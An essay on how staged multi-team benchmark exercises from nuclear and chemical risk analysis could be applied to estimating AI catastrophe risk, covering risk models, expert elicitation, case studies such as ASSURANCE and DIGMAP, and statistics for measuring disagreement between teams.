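# Multi-team benchmark exercises for AI catastrophe risk estimates

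## What a benchmark exercise is and why AI risk estimates might need one

A benchmark exercise is a study in which several independent teams analyse the same risk problem and compare their results. Nuclear safety analysts have run a staged version since the 1980s. Each team starts with its own method, and the teams then repeat the analysis, sharing more of it each time. If the results converge once every team uses the same model, for example, then the choice of model probably caused much of the earlier disagreement.

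Estimates of AI catastrophe risk are usually the work of a single group. The group picks a threat model, meaning a description of who or what could cause a given harm with AI, by what route and under what conditions. It then works out a method for turning that description into a number, chooses the inputs and publishes the result. A reader who sees "1% a year" cannot tell how much the group's choices affected the figure.

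A second estimate doesn't necessarily help, because it may define the risk differently. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, put the yearly chance that a lone attacker or a group of up to five people causes an epidemic at 0.15%, rising to 1.0% if AI systems passed certain capability thresholds and nobody added safeguards. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% given several hypothetical AI capabilities. Righetti counted epidemics with at least 10,000 deaths, while the survey question set the minimum at 100,000, which should make his figure higher. But he counted only epidemics caused by very small groups or lone attackers, which should make it lower. The two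 sources also assumed different AI capabilities. Their similar figures may therefore reflect real agreement, or the different definitions may be hiding a disagreement.

Estimates for the broadest questions differ widely. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.001 and a group of concerned participants put it at 0.25, 250 times as high.

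### How a risk model works

A risk model is a structure that turns a threat model into a probability or an expected loss. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a paper from the research organisation SaferAI, calculate risk as the product of how often someone sets off a chain of events, the probability that the chain runs to its end, and the harm if it does. For deliberate misuse they split the frequency into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes:

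$$\text{expected yearly harm} = N \times a \times (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_k) \times H$$

Here $N$ is the number of attackers, $a$ is the number of attempts each attacker makes per year, each $p$ is the chance of completing one step given success in the steps before it, and $H$ is the harm from a successful attack.

Suppose 200 criminal groups each make 50 ransomware attempts a year against small firms, or 10,000 attempts in all (the figures are only for illustration). To succeed, a group has to get into the firm's network (probability 0.5), gain administrator rights (0.4) and encrypt the files before anyone notices (0.2). The chance of doing all three is 0.04, so 400 attempts succeed. If each causes a loss of $100,000, the expected loss is $40 million a year. Analysts call each of the six inputs to this calculation a risk factor.

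If none of the attackers uses AI, that $40 million is the baseline. If AI tools then draw in another 100 groups and raise the chance of gaining administrator rights from 0.4 to 0.6, there are 15,000 attempts, 900 of them succeed, and the loss is $90 million. The $50 million increase is the uplift. Murray and colleagues take their baselines mostly from historical rates and case studies, and note that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no real baseline of this kind.

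In the same calculation, modest differences compound. A second team that halved each of the six values would get $625,000, one sixty-fourth of the first team's baseline, although none of its inputs would look outrageous next to the first team's.

To estimate uplift, Murray and colleagues ask experts how a risk factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. The tasks come from a capability benchmark, a set of tasks for measuring what an AI model can do. SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), for instance, relies partly on Cybench, a collection of 40 security puzzles in areas such as cryptography and web security. A benchmark exercise, despite the similar name, compares the work of risk analysts and doesn't test an AI model. The analysts may or may not use scores from a capability benchmark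 as evidence.

### Trees and networks

Most risk models have more branches than the ransomware sum, and analysts can draw them in several ways. One is a fault tree, where the analyst starts from the harmful event and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it, joining them with AND and OR. The analyst multiplies the probabilities at each AND, and at each OR works out the chance that at least one route succeeds. For example, if attackers can get in through a phishing email (0.3) or a software flaw (0.2), and the two are independent, the chance that they get in is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44.

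An event tree runs the other way, from an initiating event through the success or failure of each safeguard to a range of outcomes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) outlines one that begins with the release of an AI model able to devise convincing phishing schemes. It branches on whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the attacks, and whether the attackers reach critical infrastructure. Both kinds of tree belong to probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which engineers use to estimate the probability of accidents by breaking them into events and combining the events' probabilities.

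A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable's probability depends on the states of the variables that point to it. An analyst can use one to represent a common cause of several steps, and to update the whole estimate when new evidence about any part of it comes in.

The common cause can change the estimate a good deal. Say half of all attackers are skilled and get through each of two steps with probability 0.9, while the rest get through each step with probability 0.1. On average each step succeeds half the time, so a modeller who treats the steps as independent gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A modeller who includes attacker skill gets 0.41 (half of 0.81 plus half of 0.01). The two modellers can therefore publish different risks even if they agree on how often each step succeeds.

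### Doubt inside an estimate and disagreement between estimates

AI catastrophes have no historical record, so many of the values in these models are experts' estimates. Formal procedures for obtaining probabilities or quantities from experts are called expert elicitation. In a Delphi study, for example, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of each other's reasons, and answer again. Murray and colleagues use a variant in which experts estimate alone, discuss their answers as a group, and then revise them. The organisers then combine the revised figures. For every question, each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. A computer repeatedly draws values from the resulting distributions (a Monte Carlo simulation) to produce a range for the total risk.

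That range is easy to misread. Murray and colleagues state that their experts' intervals reflect lack of knowledge within the bounds of the model. The intervals do not account for the possibility that another competent team would have built a different model.

Righetti went further than most in checking his own numbers. His estimate is 1.0%, with a wide 90% interval of 0.15% to 13%. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of prediction) reviewed his report and gave their own values for his six parameters, along with overall judgements. Their median was 0.6%, with an interval from 0.1% to 3.3%. This is decent evidence that his inputs weren't eccentric, but much weaker evidence of what eleven people would have estimated independently, since the reviewers had his report and model in front of them. Righetti writes that any single assessment relies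 heavily on subjective judgement, and cites studies of nuclear terrorism and of laboratory accidents that reached vastly different conclusions even with similar models.

The laboratory dispute shows how far apart estimates from the same data can be. *Gain-of-Function Research*, a 2016 ethical analysis, reports that Lipsitch and Inglesby used infection records from high-containment laboratories to estimate a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic per laboratory per year. Fouchier, whose own research on the H5N1 flu virus was at issue, started from the same records, argued that his special precautions lowered the risk, and estimated one pandemic every 33 billion years. If both are rates for a single laboratory, they differ by a factor of more than three million. Sharing data did very little to narrow the gap, because they disagreed about what the data implied for one particular laboratory.

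Analysts can at least show a risk estimate separately from the spread in its underlying sources, such as differing expert opinions. Touzet and colleagues, drawing on the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, contrast a single risk curve with a family of curves. A single curve gives the probability of exceeding each level of damage, but it blends the sources together. In a family of curves, the distance between the curves represents the spread in the sources.

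Even a clean record of each expert's probability may not show why they disagree. Lohn suggests that some of the disagreement about AI risk comes from imprecise terms. In his model, $C$ is an expert's certainty that a catastrophe will happen, $N$ is the certainty that it won't, the remainder is ignorance, and the probability is $C/(C+N)$. With $C = 0.0005$ in both cases, an expert with $N = 0.4995$ gives a probability of 0.001 and an expert with $N = 0.0015$ gives 0.25. This reproduces the whole 250-fold gap between the sceptics and the concerned group, even though the two experts differ only over the case against catastrophe and how much they don't know. Lohn doesn't think this is what happened, since the groups' stated arguments suggest they also differed about the case for catastrophe, but nobody asked them the extra question that would have settled it.

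### The case for several models

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct argument for having more than one risk model. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, it reports an emerging consensus that the field should expect to need several models, partly because different questions call for different designs. A regulator who wants to know whether an AI system has crossed a risk threshold needs a model that is clear near the threshold, while someone choosing between safeguards needs one that gets the causal routes right.

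They also favour using several models on the same question, much as climate scientists and epidemiologists do. They say confidence should rise when models with different assumptions agree, and that disagreements help identify which structural assumptions matter most. They add that two models might give very different figures for yearly damage and still rank the available safeguards in the same order, which could be all a decision-maker needs.

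If several teams model the same scenario with different structures, their results are hard to compare. One team's tree might give the yearly probability of a successful attack, while another's network gives the probability that losses exceed some threshold. A step in one model may also have no counterpart in the other.

Several of these authors build such models themselves. Murray and his colleagues at SaferAI developed the scenario method described above, and Jackson and Raman proposed a Bayesian-network approach in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). They know the practical problems first-hand, but they also have some stake in the field having room for many models. Their case rests on reasoning, analogy with other sciences and the participants' views. They compare the assumptions and strengths of the SaferAI and Bayesian-network methods, but do not run both on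 the same problem.

Divergence between teams' estimates is also much more informative when only one thing is changed at a time. Suppose one team reports an expected loss of $40 million and another reports $4 billion. If they used different model structures, read different evidence, defined "loss" differently and had different intuitions about criminals, the gap could come from any of these, or from larger disagreements that partly cancel. A reader would learn that something is wrong but couldn't tell where.

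The same issue came up in a dispute in the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's plain-language account of its method. One reader preferred to ask experts directly about the total risk. He argued that if experts agree on the narrow questions but not on the total, they must disagree about the modelling, and that an organiser who asks only the narrow questions "hides the massive uncertainty in an organizer-chosen model". SaferAI replied that experts often read even narrow questions differently, so a broad question would leave each of them picturing a different scenario. Both points seem right, but they support different approaches. SaferAI acknowledged that it had not yet compared the two because it lacked the time and the money to pay the experts.

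A staged benchmark exercise would cover both. But as of 6 December 2026, no research group appears to have published one on an AI threat model, and Jackson and colleagues describe none.

Such an exercise would begin with a specification, a document that defines what every team should estimate: the outcome, the period, the actors, the AI capability, the safeguards and the baseline. In the own-model stage, each team builds its own risk model and chooses its own inputs, which may reveal what an organiser's model would have hidden. In the shared-model stage, all the teams use one risk model but still choose their own values for its risk factors. In the shared-input stage, they also receive the same evidence, and finally the same values. Any difference that remains after that must come from how they do the calculation.

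## How nuclear exercises hold one part of the analysis fixed at a time

The staged design comes from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service, which began a series of four nuclear exercises in the 1980s. Poucet (1991), in *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development*, lists their subjects as the reliability of safety systems, common cause failures, human error and whole accident sequences. According to *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987), the JRC wanted to assess the quality of the available methods and the uncertainty of their results, and hoped eventually to develop procedures that everyone could accept.

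### From free choice to common data

In the first exercise, on systems reliability, all the teams analysed the same safety system. They first drew their own fault trees and chose their own failure data. The coordinators then gave everyone a common fault tree, and after that common data as well.

Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps, and cooling fails only if both fail. Team A thinks each pump has a 0.01 chance of failing when needed and treats the failures as independent, so it estimates a 0.0001 chance that cooling fails. Team B puts each pump's chance of failing at 0.02 and adds a 0.001 chance that a single cause, such as a flooded pump room, disables both. Its estimate is about 0.0014, 14 times as high.

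If the coordinators impose Team B's tree, Team A has to put a value on the shared cause. Say it picks 0.0005, which raises its answer to 0.0006. The gap between the teams shrinks from a factor of 14 to 2.3, so most of it came from the tree. If the coordinators also give both teams the same data, the answers should match. If they don't, someone has made a mistake or the teams' software handles the calculation differently.

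The order of the steps affects the diagnosis, though. If the coordinators had first told both teams to use 0.01 for each pump, Team B would have got 0.0011 and Team A 0.0001. The gap would still be a factor of 11, and the choice of data would look almost irrelevant. Team A's original tree left out the shared cause, so a disagreement about its value couldn't show up until the trees matched. Coordinators therefore need a rule for dividing up the spread as well as a sequence of stages.

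Poucet's abstract gives no figure for the spread at any stage of the real exercise. But *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) cites a 1986 paper by co-author Aniello Amendola for the related finding that individual teams' error ranges were significantly narrower than the range of values across the teams.

### Common causes and human error

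The flooded pump room in the example is a common cause failure, the subject of the JRC's second exercise. Ten teams worked through the same problems about the auxiliary feedwater system (a backup water supply) of the Grohnde reactor in West Germany. They had to identify, model and quantify failures that depend on each other. Because engineers install spare pumps so that one can fail harmlessly, the result depends heavily on the chance of several failing together.

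Data on joint failures are usually scarce, so analysts borrow them from other systems. *Benchmark exercise of the European Community on common cause failure* (1986), one contractor's final report, warns of two types of error analysts can make when they apply data to a system with a different number of spares. Both lead to extremely pessimistic results. An AI team could make a similar error by applying the joint failure rate of two safeguards at one company to another company that has four safeguards.

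The third exercise dealt with human error. Poucet (1988), in *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*, reports that fifteen teams from eleven countries took part, including some from industry, utilities and licensing bodies. Analysts have many methods for estimating the chance that an operator makes a mistake. If each team uses a different one, the coordinators can't tell whether a high estimate comes from the method or the team.

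Separating the effect of the method from the effect of the team takes at least two teams per method. Differences between teams that use the same method show how much room it leaves for judgement. If results differ more between methods than between teams using the same method, the method itself probably matters. *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008), a review funded by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, recommends having several teams use each method and making the teams' expertise roughly equal. It compares the problem to marking essays. Two markers with the same marking scheme may disagree about how good an essay is, or they may agree about that and still give it different grades. Experts who give probabilities can presumably differ in both ways too.

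Poucet's abstract doesn't give the size of either kind of variation, but the JRC's first exercise on a chemical plant offers some evidence. Four of its eleven teams went through every plausible break in a pipe or component of an ammonia storage plant, and the others began with a systematic review of how the process could go wrong. Boring and colleagues report that the two groups reached quite different results, and that teams within each group also differed because both methods left them a lot of freedom. The coordinators then set the teams a series of smaller exercises to find the causes. Much of the variation came from input data. For example, teams that calculated failure frequencies with fault trees got considerably different values from teams that looked them up in historical records.

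This suggests that the organisers of an AI exercise would learn more if six teams used three methods than if each team used a different one. They could assign two teams to SaferAI's scenario method, two to Bayesian networks and two to direct judgement of the total risk.

The JRC's fourth and last exercise covered whole accident sequences, from the initial fault to the various states of damage at the plant. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, describes it as a logical extension of the other three, and it incorporated their work on systems, dependence and human error. An AI exercise could reasonably begin with part of a threat model too, such as the steps between an attacker's first contact with an AI system and a working attack plan.

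### ASSURANCE

The most useful numbers come from ASSURANCE, a project that the JRC and Denmark's Risø National Laboratory coordinated from 1998 to 2001. Seven teams analysed a real ammonia store with a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten smaller pressurised tanks, pipelines, and places for ships and trucks to unload.

The teams received the plant's documents, visited the site once and sent in questions. All communication with the plant's staff went through the coordinators, to give the teams equal conditions (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses*). Each team then made its own list of possible accidents. All of them found the most severe ones, but every list also contained accidents that others had left out. To make their results comparable, the teams agreed that everyone would analyse 11 reference scenarios, such as the rupture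 of a particular pipe.

Six teams estimated how often each accident would happen. For the rupture of one 10-inch pipe, the highest estimate was 20,000 times the lowest. Two of the teams' assumptions explain how a gap like this can arise. Both multiplied a failure rate per metre per year by the length of the pipe and by the fraction of the year in which the plant uses it:

$$10^{-7} \times 100 \times \frac{20}{8760} \approx 2 \times 10^{-8}$$

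$$2 \times 10^{-7} \times 900 \times 1 \approx 2 \times 10^{-4}$$

The second result is about 8,000 times the first, but the teams' estimates of how often pipes fail differ only by a factor of two. The rest of the gap arises because one team assumed 100 metres of pipe that carries ammonia for 20 hours a year, and the other assumed 900 metres that carries it all the time.

Lauridsen and colleagues concluded that the scenarios' wording was ambiguous and that the teams had too little contact with the plant's staff. So they arranged a second calculation in which the teams shared some assumptions, for instance that every pipe was 10 metres long, that the 10-inch pipe was in use for 8,000 hours a year, and that ten trucks a year came to unload. The teams still chose their own models and failure rates. For the 10-inch pipe, the two teams above now differed by a factor of two, and the spread across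 all the teams fell to about 6.

The common assumptions don't fully explain that fall. The team with the highest first estimate had already assumed 10 metres of pipe and 8,000 hours of use, and the risk of external impacts had dominated its result. Its estimate still fell from 4 in 10,000 to about 5 in a million, so it must have changed something else. If it had kept its first figure, the spread would have been a factor of about 500.

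The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest for all the accidents the teams compared, calculated from the frequencies in Lauridsen and colleagues' report.

| Accident | Spread at first | Spread with common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Leak from the 8-inch feed pipe | 42 | 26 |
| Break in a 4-inch pipe from the refrigerated tank | 12 | 19 |
| Rupture of the 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
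| Rupture of a 20-inch pipe | 100 | 15 |
| Break in a 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Failure of the ship unloading arm | 1,400 | 620 |
| Failure of the truck unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of the refrigerated tank | 100 | 50 |
| Rupture of a pressurised tank | 26 | 33 |
| Rupture of a ship's tank | 250 | 250 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

The median spread fell from about 150 to 44, partly because the teams used common assumptions and partly because some of them also changed other things. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the new spread as basically a factor of 10 to 100, with the truck unloading arm as the only exception. That is a bit generous, since the spread is also well over 100 for the ship unloading arm, the ship's tank and the truck's tank.

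For the truck's tank, one team's estimate rose from 7.4 in a billion to 4.7 in a million, although that team had assumed the agreed ten deliveries a year from the start. Something else must have changed here too, perhaps the failure rate it used. Without this team, the spread would have been 80. Coordinators who want to learn from the difference between two stages need a log of everything each team changes, including changes nobody asked for.

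The spread can also widen without anyone making a mistake. A team that assumes a short pipe and a high failure rate may get nearly the same answer as a team that assumes a long pipe and a low one. Once the coordinators fix the length, the teams' answers move apart because they still disagree about the failure rate. This could easily happen in an AI exercise, and its organisers shouldn't treat a wider spread at a later stage as a sign that the stage has failed.

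For the truck unloading arm, five of the six teams gave estimates within a factor of 40 of each other. The sixth split the accident into four causes: a mechanical rupture, a truck moving by accident, a defective flange and a badly connected one. It found general failure data only for the rupture and had to guess the other three, and the guesses dominated its result. Lauridsen and colleagues call the estimate exceptionally pessimistic and note that the spread would look normal without it. But trucks do sometimes move by accident, so the sixth team may have been the only one to count causes that the others' data missed. It may also have guessed badly, and we can't tell which by comparing the six estimates.

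ASSURANCE didn't go on to impose a common model. To measure the effect of the models, the coordinators would have had to run all of them on the same inputs, which they found impossible because the models contained different events. They measured disagreement only about events that all the teams had included, and described the differences between models in words. This is a practical reason to impose a common fault tree before common data, because each shared value then corresponds to an event in every team's tree.

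### Disagreement about what an accident is

The teams also estimated how far dangerous concentrations of ammonia would spread, and again they disagreed partly because they defined the scenario differently. For the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some teams assumed that all the ammonia escaped into the air at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held, so ammonia escaped only by evaporating through the damaged roof. One team assumed that 40% of the roof had broken. Lauridsen and colleagues rate the definition of the scenario as the most important source of uncertainty in their assessment of consequences.

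Other disagreements reflected real ignorance. When refrigerated ammonia spills from a ship onto water, some dissolves and some evaporates. The teams' estimates of the share that evaporates ran from 8% to 60%, depending on which publications and experiments they relied on, so better wording wouldn't have narrowed the range much. In calm weather, their estimates of the distance at which the gas would kill 1% of people ran from 65 metres to 10 kilometres.

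An AI exercise would probably have both problems. "AI-enabled attack" could mean an attack that was impossible without AI, one that AI made cheaper, or one in which the attacker only asked a chatbot a question. The organisers could fix that ambiguity in the specification, but not the lack of data on how much a new AI system helps a determined attacker. They would want to know which problem they were facing before spending money on another round.

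The ASSURANCE teams agreed more on the ranking of the accidents than on their frequencies. In the first calculation, all six ranked the rupture of a truck's tank last, and four ranked the failure of the ship unloading arm first. When the teams used common assumptions, two no longer ranked the truck's tank last, so even the ranking depended somewhat on how the coordinators had defined the problem.

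The seventh team counted how many independent barriers would have to fail before an accident could happen, instead of estimating frequencies, and its ranking was completely different. Lauridsen and colleagues say this was mainly because the method ignored how strong each barrier was. A list of an AI company's safeguards that omits how often each one fails would have the same weakness.

### Reviewing an existing analysis

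The JRC later tried a lighter format in BEQUAR, which Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini (2007) describe in *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment*. Experts from nine countries, working in national teams, acted as inspectors and independently reviewed an existing risk analysis of a Hungarian plant that handled sulphur dioxide and ethanol. They examined the accident scenarios, frequencies and consequences, and all used the same software to calculate how their changes would affect the risk in the surrounding area.

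This is close to what Righetti did when he gave eleven reviewers his model and asked for their own values. It costs less than commissioning several analyses, and regulators may care more about whether reviewers agree than whether modellers do. But nobody yet knows which structure is right for an AI threat model, and BEQUAR's format would leave out the most interesting part, the models the reviewers would have built from scratch.

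### Digital control systems: the same numbers in different models

A more recent exercise, DIGMAP, reversed the JRC's order by giving the teams common data and letting them choose their models. *International case study comparing PSA modeling approaches for nuclear digital I&C* (Porthin, Shin and colleagues, 2023) describes this project of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. (PSA is another name for PRA, and I&C stands for instrumentation and control.) Eight organisations took part between 2017 and 2021, and six of them built models.

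The participants worked on an imaginary plant with a digital protection system, which detects trouble and starts the safety equipment. They agreed to analyse one accident, the loss of the main water supply, and to use the same failure rates for each part of the digital system and the same model of the pumps and valves. They left out the power supply and anything the plant's operators might do by hand. These choices limited the comparison to how each organisation modelled the digital system, which was what they wanted to study.

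This mostly avoided the problem that had stopped ASSURANCE, because the reference case broke the system down into parts and supplied a value for each. Teams that wanted a simpler model could combine the values first. The models ranged in size from 64 basic events (the individual failures at the bottom of a fault tree) to 5,857, but size wasn't a good guide to how different they were. The three teams that modelled the system in most detail produced broadly similar models, even though one had fewer than half as many basic events as either of the others.

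The first comparison of results showed extreme variation, caused by the old problem of common cause failures. The teams had made different choices about which components could fail together, and one of the most important was whether a single cause could disable both halves of the protection system. The participants worried that these differences would stop them learning anything about the rest of the modelling, so they agreed on a shared, cautious grouping of the components. They thought both views about the two halves had merit, and encouraged the modellers to calculate the result with and without a link between the halves.

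That was sensible, but once everybody adopts the same grouping, the final results agree better partly because the participants have removed their largest disagreement by convention. A reader who saw only the final figures would think the field was more settled than it is. In an AI exercise, the equivalent question might be whether one jailbreak (a prompt that gets an AI system to ignore its safeguards) also defeats the other safeguards. The organisers could fix an answer to study everything else, as long as they also published the results they had before fixing it.

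The DIGMAP participants also changed some of the shared values after seeing early results. The imaginary plant had four divisions of digital controls but only one set of each type of safety equipment, so they adjusted the mechanical failure rates to keep mechanical and digital failures in proportion. This could not make the rates less accurate, because the plant was invented and had no true rates. In an exercise on a real AI threat model, a similar adjustment would amount to altering the evidence to make the comparison more interesting.

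Porthin and colleagues asked each team to report the frequency of damage to the reactor core, the failure probabilities of three safety signals, and the first 100 minimal cut sets for each of these four results. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that is just enough to cause the bad outcome. The coordinators can use these lists to check whether two teams with the same total attribute it to the same failures. AI risk models with a tree structure could produce such lists quite easily.

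The agency has since run a follow-up, DIGMORE, with a more realistic plant and five organisations. Dang, Roewekamp and Bareith (2026) write in *OECD/NEA Working Group on Risk Assessment (WGRISK)* that it was in its final reporting phase in July 2026, and that they expected the agency's safety committee to endorse it by the end of the year.

### Codes for the consequences of an accident

The same working group has also compared the computer codes that estimate what happens to people and land after a radioactive release. Six organisations from five countries took part, each using a different code. The work began in late 2023, and the safety committee endorsed the report in June 2026.

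The organisers chose a very simple problem, in which an invented plant surrounded by flat ground releases three radioactive substances from a stack over one hour. The teams calculated the consequences in 12 kinds of weather, at 14 distances between 183 metres and 100 kilometres. A grid like this shows where results from different codes differ as well as by how much. The codes' results for how the cloud spreads agreed well in unstable air and less well in stable air, where they were sensitive to each code's settings.

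Agreement also got worse further along the calculation. Dang and colleagues report that doses from the two main exposure routes were similar across the codes. The dose from eating contaminated food varied most, because the codes make different assumptions about the food chain. The final risk figures had wider ranges than the earlier steps because they combined all these differences with national choices about how to convert a dose into a risk. Dang and colleagues don't quantify these ranges in their overview.

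They say that the user effect, the part of the spread that comes from how people interpret the problem and set up the code, had a significant influence. The teams clarified the problem in each of three rounds of calculation, and the user effect shrank. But because only one organisation ran each code, the design can't fully separate the effect of the code from the effect of the people running it. Lauridsen and colleagues mention that different analysts using the same code have often obtained significantly different results. Having two teams run at least one of the codes would have helped to separate the two effects.

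AI exercises would probably also need several rounds for participants to agree on what the organisers are asking, since specialists needed more than one attempt even on a problem this simple.

### Real systems, invented systems and meetings

Organisers have to decide early whether the reference system should be real. An advantage of a real system is that people can look up details such as the length of a pipe. With an invented system, the coordinators have to make up an answer to each question they didn't foresee, and the DIGMAP participants alternated several times between defining their case and agreeing on what it meant.

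The owners of real systems want secrecy, though. The company behind the ASSURANCE plant insisted on anonymity, so the coordinators changed the descriptions of the surroundings and the weather. They also invented a denser population near the plant, to keep the especially large uncertainty about harm at long distances and low doses from obscuring everything else. The JRC also disguised the BEQUAR plant and altered some of the data and calculations in the original risk analysis. The organisers of an AI exercise could similarly start with a real AI system and its actual safeguards, then change the details that would identify the company or help an attacker.

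Having a real system doesn't guarantee that the teams will understand it. ASSURANCE had a site visit, written common assumptions and an extensive question-and-answer process before the quantitative work began, and the pipe lengths the teams used still differed by hundreds of metres. An easy precaution would be to have every team write down its reading of the problem before calculating anything, including quantities that seem too obvious to mention. The coordinators could then compare these statements and correct the specification before anyone has seen another team's results.

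Reporting formats need the same attention. Boring and colleagues note that the coordinators of the chemical exercises found it very difficult to compare estimates because the teams had presented them so differently. They also point out that nobody checked the estimates against real data, so the exercises couldn't show which method was most accurate.

Meetings between stages are harder to get right. In ASSURANCE, the teams met after identifying the hazards and again after the first full calculation, and the second meeting led to the recalculation that greatly reduced the spread. But meetings also show the teams which of them is the outlier, and that team may move towards the group for that reason alone. If a new pipe length explains a team's new figure, anyone can confirm this by redoing the arithmetic. It is harder to judge the unexplained fall in the highest estimate for the 10-inch pipe,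 or a team's lower guess about criminals' skill after a workshop. AI risk estimates contain many values that nobody can check by arithmetic, so each team should submit its results before every meeting and give a reason for each value it changes afterwards.

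## Measuring how much each source adds to the disagreement

The ratios of highest to lowest estimate from ASSURANCE are easy to read, but each depends on only two teams and tends to grow as more teams join. To work out how much of a disagreement came from the choice of model, organisers need a measure that uses every team's result and can be split into parts, such as the variance of the logarithms of the estimates.

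Each team $i$ reports a yearly risk $r_i$, and the organisers take its base-10 logarithm, $x_i = \log_{10} r_i$. A tenfold difference between two teams then counts as 1 wherever it falls on the scale. With $n$ teams and an average of $\bar{x}$, the variance is

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

When two independent causes each push the logged results up or down, their variances add. The organisers can therefore hold one cause fixed and take any drop in variance as that cause's contribution.

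Here is an invented example with five teams.

| Team | Own-model result | Logarithm | Shared-model result | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | −5 | 0.0001 | −4 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | −4 | 0.0002 | −3.70 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | −3.52 | 0.0005 | −3.30 |
| 4 | 0.001 | −3 | 0.001 | −3 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −2 | 0.002 | −2.70 |
| Variance | | 1.25 | | 0.27 |

Fixing the model removed 0.98 of the 1.25 variance, or about 78%. Measured by the standard deviation (the square root of the variance), a typical team went from a factor of 13 above or below the average to a factor of 3.3. The organisers would attribute 78% of the disagreement to the teams' models and the other 22% to the values the teams chose. After the shared-input stage, the organisers could split the 22% in the same way.

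Measuring how much each source adds to the disagreement only works if all the teams report the same kind of figure. Suppose a team's beliefs follow a bell curve on the log scale, and its 90% interval runs from a tenth of the median to ten times the median. The mean of this distribution is about 2.7 times the median, so two teams with identical beliefs would seem to disagree if one reported the mean and the other the median. Zero has no logarithm, so the organisers would have to ask any team that answers "zero" for a small positive number instead.

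### How little five teams prove

The 78% is an exact description of these five teams, but a poor guide to what another five would have done. HELM's *Interval Estimation for the Variance* (2008), a university teaching text, covers the standard way to express this uncertainty. If the logged results are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true variance is

$$\frac{(n-1)s^2}{11.14} \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{(n-1)s^2}{0.484}$$

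where the two divisors come from the chi-squared distribution for five teams. The interval runs from about 0.45 to 10.3 for the own-model stage and from about 0.10 to 2.3 for the shared-model stage. In the first case, a typical team might be a factor of 5 from the average or a factor of 1,600.

The two intervals overlap a lot. If different teams had taken part in each stage, the 95% interval for the change in variance would run from a 98% fall to a doubling. The organisers would need about 16 teams per stage for an 80% chance of detecting a 78% fall, and nearly 70 for a 50% fall.

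Even these figures assume a normal distribution. *1-Sample Standard Deviation Test*, a technical paper from the statistics software company Minitab, warns that the chi-squared method can be extremely inaccurate when data are skewed or have extreme values. AI risk estimates could easily have both problems. If Team 1 had answered 1 in 100 million, the first variance would have been 5.3 instead of 1.25.

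Many researchers prefer the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the results. *Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) used it to measure the spread in results among 164 teams of finance researchers who tested the same hypotheses on the same trading data. One team's estimate of the yearly change in market efficiency was 74,491%, which pushed the standard deviation to over 5,800 percentage points, while the interquartile range was 6.7 points.

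In the invented example, the middle half of the results spans a factor of 10 at first and a factor of 5 with the shared model. The square of this span on a log scale, which is comparable with a variance, falls by 51%, while the variance falls by 78%. The figures differ because Teams 1 and 5 account for 90% of the original variance. Organisers should publish both measures, along with every team's result.

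### Comparing the same teams at each stage

Five teams can provide more evidence than this if the same five take part throughout. An unusually pessimistic team then affects both variances, so the effect of which teams happened to sign up partly cancels out. In the table, the teams keep their order, and their logged results at the two stages have a correlation of 0.98. The Pitman-Morgan test, which compares two variances measured on the same subjects, uses that correlation and gives a 95% interval of 58% to 88% for the fall in variance, though it also assumes normality.

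Real teams may be much less consistent. *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein and Portner, 2025) is probably the closest study outside engineering to a staged benchmark exercise. In it, 146 research teams estimated how much DACA, a US immigration programme, affected full-time employment. They did this three times, first with few constraints, then with a common research design, and finally with a common design and data that the organisers had already cleaned.

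The correlation between a team's first and second results was about 0.2, and both correlations with its third result were below 0.1. With correlations this low, tracking the same teams would not have narrowed the interval in the invented example.

The unweighted interquartile range rose from 3.7 percentage points to 4.3, then fell to 2.7, while the standard deviation rose from 9.5 to 10.1 because some extreme results remained. None of the planned tests found a significant change in the variance of the estimates. Huntington-Klein and Portner had calculated that 90 researchers would give them an 85% chance of detecting a 15% fall between two stages. That looks optimistic, because with normally distributed results and no correlation between stages, the standard test would need well over 1,000 teams.

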